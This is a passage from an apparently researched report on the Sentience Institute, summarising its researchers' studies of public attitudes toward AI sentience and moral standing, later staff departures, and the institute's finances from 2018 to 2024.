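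A correlation can't show whether fear reduces sympathy, but Pauketat's later experiments offer better evidence. For *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), she and her colleagues described an AI to different people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience increased people's moral consideration for the AI more than autonomy did, while autonomy did more to make it seem threatening. Fear and sympathy therefore seem to have partly different causes, so people may be able to fear an AI without caring less about what it might feel.

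The team's other papers from 2025 also used the AIMS data. One, led by Justin Bullock, found that trust in government, companies and AI systems, together with perceived risk, predicts support for regulation. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis studied what people expect from such a future. Pauketat studies these expectations because they can influence what people design and which policies they adopt.

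### Ali Ladak on which AIs matter

Ladak has postgraduate degrees in economics and cognitive science. He previously evaluated social policies at a consultancy and compared health and development programmes at Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities.

In his main philosophical paper, *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, Ladak (2023) questions the institute's starting point. He accepts that a sentient AI would matter for its own sake but doubts that only sentient AIs would. After reviewing nine proposed criteria, he makes a case for two other kinds of AI: one that is conscious and has preferences and goals but to which nothing feels good or bad, and one that is not conscious but whose preferences and goals are complex enough to give it moral standing.

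The conscious kind is easier to accept. A being that was aware of its life and had plans for it would seem to lose something by being destroyed, even if it could not suffer. For the non-conscious kind, Ladak needs to explain why frustrated goals are bad for a system that experiences nothing. One possible defence is that people can be wronged without ever knowing it, for instance when someone breaks a promise to them after their death. But those people were conscious when they formed their wishes, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. It is also hard to say how complex a system's goals must be, and AI agents already pursue elaborate ones. A low threshold could include many systems that feel nothing, the kind of overexpansion that Anthis and Paez warned about.

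In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 people on Prolific pairs of AI descriptions and asked which AI it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random on 11 features, such as intelligence, autonomy, language and purpose, so the team could compare many features in a single experiment. Each person saw only seven of the features, to keep the task manageable. The team described behaviour, for example "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", so that people who think machines can't feel could still answer.

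All 11 features made harming an AI seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like body and from prosociality, which covered expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating with humans and acting on moral judgments. Because people had to choose between two AIs each time, these results rank AIs against each other and don't show that anyone thought harming them was seriously wrong. Prolific users also differ from the public, though that matters less for comparing features than for estimating how many people hold a view.

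Harris and Anthis had warned in their review that the artificial minds at greatest risk of suffering on a large scale might exist entirely inside computers. If they are right, the importance of a human-like body is a problem, because people could overlook the minds that most need protection if they sympathise mainly with friendly machines that look human.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people to rate the mental and moral qualities of 26 real and familiar entities, 14 of them AIs. People thought AIs had some ability to plan and act but very little ability to feel, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They were more willing to hold AIs responsible, and blamed a self-driving Tesla for harm about as much as they would a chimpanzee.

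The rating for ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the 2021 AIMS survey, in which people gave the AIs of the time an average of 34 out of 100 for experiencing emotions. This may be partly because people notice a chatbot's lack of feeling more when they rate it alongside rocks and animals. People's views about machine minds seem to depend a good deal on what they compare the machines with.

### Dello-Iacovo and other colleagues

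Michael Dello-Iacovo handled hiring and contact with donors, edited the reports on the 2021 and 2023 AIMS surveys, and wrote about longtermism and how animal farming might end. The way it ends could matter for the far future, because a successful moral campaign might lead people to protect other beings later, whereas cheap cultured meat might close farms without changing anyone's view of animals.

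J. Mohorčich, a political scientist and the institute's first hire, studied how societies adopt new technologies. Spencer Case, a research fellow with a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Colorado Boulder, specialised in the question of whether there are objective moral facts.

Brad Saad, also a philosopher, wrote about the risks of computer simulations and about digital suffering. He and Adam Bradley proposed that developers should build advanced digital minds only if they can infer what the minds are experiencing from how the minds function, and should then keep them out of states that indicate suffering. It is hard to know which states those are because researchers disagree about how experience relates to what a system does.

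Katerina Manoli, who trained in philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, joined the institute as a researcher while working on a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig. She led two experiments on what she, Pauketat and Anthis call the AI double standard. People read about either a human or an AI assistant that had done something wrong. Anthis reported that reading about the AI made people think worse of AIs in general in both experiments, while reading about the human made them think worse of humans in general in only one. Only one experiment therefore showed the double standard, but both suggest that one badly behaved chatbot could harm the reputation of other chatbots.

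Manoli has also surveyed and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a companion. She and her colleagues describe "digital companionship" as a new kind of relationship between people and AI. Heavy users are well placed to describe such a relationship, but studying only them can't show how common it is.

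## Who left, where did they go, and who remains?

The institute announced new hires more reliably than departures. For most people who left, the best evidence is what they later wrote about their own careers, though for some the only evidence is that their names stopped appearing.

### The early staff

Witwicki stepped down as executive director around mid-2020 and stayed on the board. Neither her biography nor that year's summary gives a reason. J. Mohorčich, hired in October 2017, later became an assistant professor of political science at Lehman College in New York. The institute's team page lists Mohorčich as a former research fellow who now sits on the advisory board, but gives no departure date.

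Jamie Harris was a researcher at the Sentience Institute by December 2019, when it announced that he would host its new podcast. In a July 2025 post about his career, Harris called it his first job in effective altruism. He thought he got it partly because of his research blog and his unpaid work for animal groups, which he did alongside a full-time teaching job. He soon had a second job at Animal Advocacy Careers, which he co-founded and which helps people find the work that does the most for animals. In a 2020 talk, *Maximize your impact for animals*, he introduced himself as a researcher at both organisations.

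Harris probably left the institute in 2022 or early 2023, though this is an inference. The last institute report on his list of forum posts is his history of AI rights research, from August 2022. That same month, Michael Dello-Iacovo presented an episode of the podcast and told listeners they might notice a different accent. By May 2023 Harris was recruiting staff for Leaf, a charity for exceptional teenagers that he ran almost alone for three years. His name is also on a 2024 paper from the institute, but papers often come out long after the work is finished.

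Harris later worked for Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. He now leads a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs online courses for people who want to do more good. He is also president of Leaf's board and has a small role at a fund that supports effective altruism projects. He does not say in his written account why he left the institute.

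### The people who joined in 2022

The institute grew most in 2022. Early that year, 108 people applied to be a generalist and 98 to be a researcher, and the institute hired one generalist and two researchers (Sentience Institute, 2022). It did not name all three in its summary. Dello-Iacovo was probably the generalist, since he joined that year as "strategy lead and researcher" and handled hiring and donors.

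Dello-Iacovo left in 2024. His profile on Manifund, a site where people seek donors for their projects, dates his job at the institute from 2022 to 2024. In a funding request he posted there in mid-2024, he wrote that he had had much more time for his YouTube channel since April, which suggests he left around then. He had renamed the channel Space Science Guy and wanted to use the public's interest in space to introduce people to effective altruism and longtermism. He asked for about $23,000 to work on it full-time for six months, but raised nothing. He said that without the money, he would look for a job in research, communications or strategy. He gave no reason for leaving the institute, and it is unclear what he does now.

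Brad Saad's time at the institute is harder to date. The institute called him a "new hire" in November 2022 but added that it was not the main funder of his papers. A year later, the Sentience Institute (2023) reported that he and "another SI researcher", Ali Ladak, had won awards from New York University for early-career work on animals and AI consciousness, so he was apparently still on staff in late 2023. A copy of the team page saved in February 2026 does not list him. On his website, Saad describes himself as a senior research fellow in philosophy at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, though the text may be a few years old.

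Saad has continued to work on digital minds. He helps write the Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers research on AI consciousness and moral status, and was one of the three editors who signed its 2026 piece *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. He and a co-author also surveyed 67 experts about how quickly digital minds might spread once they exist. The experts expected these minds' total capacity for welfare to grow rapidly.

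### Who is still there?

The February 2026 copy of the team page lists four people besides the founders: research fellows Janet Pauketat and Spencer Case, and researchers Ladak and Katerina Manoli. The page is weak evidence of who worked there at the time, because Case's biography still refers to a book that "will be available" on September 7, 2023, so nobody had updated the biography for more than two years.

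Pauketat's position is the best documented. In January 2026, she signed the summary of 2025 as a research fellow. She listed several continuing projects, including one on whether people's experience with one robot in Japan affects how they treat others.

The same summary cited 2025 papers led by Ladak and Manoli, and Ladak also co-wrote the 2026 paper on the survey site Prolific. Both were still working with the institute recently, but not necessarily as employees. There is less evidence that Case was still involved, since Case's work does not appear in any summary from 2022 to 2025. Jacy Anthis was still an unpaid research fellow when he signed the 2024 tax return in May 2025, and a year later Stanford University still listed him as a co-founder of the institute. None of this later evidence shows who was on the payroll at the end of 2026.

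The institute could afford two or perhaps three full-time people in 2024, if most of its foreign spending was pay. It spent $81,805 on salaries and benefits that year and another $53,696 on "activities outside the US", according to tax data republished by Siviq. When the Sentience Institute (2023) advertised for a researcher, it offered $50,000 to $65,000 a year and had staff in the United States, Britain, Greece and Australia. Cause IQ's *Sentience Institute*, a profile that also draws on tax filings, lists one employee for 2022, but the institute hired three people that year, so the figure may leave out staff abroad.

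### The money

These are the institute's finances as reported in its tax returns:

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $184,785 | $188,418 | $35,930 |
| 2019 | $311,462 | $192,618 | $154,634 |
| 2020 | $137,812 | $94,613 | $197,833 |
| 2021 | $215,039 | $121,561 | $339,739 |
| 2022 | $210,779 | $171,641 | $310,867 |
| 2023 | $188,945 | $264,043 | $349,145 |
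| 2024 | $53,363 | $164,090 | $378,582 |

Spending halved in 2020, just after the institute's best year for revenue, so a shortage of money probably wasn't the cause. Witwicki stopped being executive director that year and Anthis started a funded doctorate. If the institute stopped paying them both, their salaries would account for much of the drop.

Spending then rose to its peak in 2023, after the new hires, and fell by 38% in 2024. Donations fell much further, from $188,945 to $46,641. Yet the institute ended 2024 with more money than it started with, because its investments gained $140,164 on paper. Without that gain, its net assets would have fallen to about $238,000. In 2022, by contrast, its net assets fell by $28,872 even though it took in $39,138 more than it spent, presumably because its investments lost value.

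The institute depended partly on a few large gifts. Leo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, *Sentience Institute*, shows that by July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $50,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $80,000. Cause IQ also lists a $50,000 grant from Founders Pledge. Three donors giving grants of that size could account for the whole fall in 2024, but the public version of the return omits donors' names.

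### "Highly funding-constrained"

The institute told donors for years that it could hire more good researchers if it had more money. In 2020 it received 123 applications for one post. Anthis wrote that the institute would have welcomed at least seven of the applicants, and put the cost of another researcher at about $55,000. A year later Ladak called the institute "highly funding-constrained" and raised the estimate to $60,000. After the 2022 hiring round, the institute said it would have been thrilled to hire at least five more people for each post. In early 2023 it had 119 applicants for a researcher post and again turned down some it would have hired with more money.

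These statements are plausible, but the institute also had savings. At the end of 2021, weeks after Ladak's appeal, it had enough to cover nearly three years at that year's rate of spending, so it could have paid for another researcher for a while. Caution limited its hiring as well as income. A small charity has good reason to be careful, since a new salary is a commitment for several years and donations can stop at any time.

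In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its two largest sources of money. The Sentience Institute told donors that this had left it and many similar organisations "scrambling for funding", and that it expected much less money in the months ahead. It had prepared for such an event by saving more than a year's expenses. On its mistakes page, it wrote that these savings turned out to be a disadvantage, because some of the funders who stepped in prioritised groups with smaller reserves.

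A funder also rejected the institute's application for a large research grant that year. The institute had stressed how open-minded and flexible it was, but the funder wanted commitment and concrete plans.

Donations to the institute were expected to fall in 2023 but barely changed: it received $188,238 in gifts and grants in 2022 and $188,945 in 2023. FTX's collapse may have prevented the institute from growing, and a year later it still expected fundraising to be difficult, partly because many new AI organisations were competing for the same money. Donations did not fall sharply until 2024.

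### Did it run out of money, or did people move on?

The shortage of money better explains why the institute did not hire more people than why staff left. No one who left has publicly blamed a lack of funds. When Dello-Iacovo's job ended, the institute still had more than a year's expenses saved. But it had spent $75,098 more than it took in during 2023, so it may have decided that it could not keep paying everyone, though it has not said so.

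The departures may also have made the shortage worse. Dello-Iacovo had been the contact for donors, and in December 2024, months after he left, Anthis wrote that the focus on research had "left us with limited time for fundraising". If nobody took over his work with donors, having fewer staff would partly explain the fall in donations.

The more flattering explanation, that the institute trained people who then took its subject elsewhere, seems only partly right. Saad fits it best, but he already had a doctorate, finished in 2019, and several published papers on consciousness when the institute hired him. Harris learned more of his professional skills there, but most of his work since has been on helping people choose careers and projects. He traces his grantmaking job partly to a project he did on a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He still writes about the institute's subjects,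 and in a 2025 post he urged animal advocates to prepare for the possibility that AI will soon transform society. Dello-Iacovo made a video about artificial sentience and brain organoids, small clusters of lab-grown brain tissue. He says a co-founder of FinalSpark, whose organoid the video discussed, watched it.

Other organisations were starting to work on digital minds as the institute shrank. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that in 2025 a group coordinated by Longview Philanthropy issued the first large-scale call for funding applications on AI consciousness and moral status, and that the AI company Anthropic expanded its work on the welfare of its models. The newsletter's review of the year also included Justin Bullock's paper based on the institute's AIMS survey.
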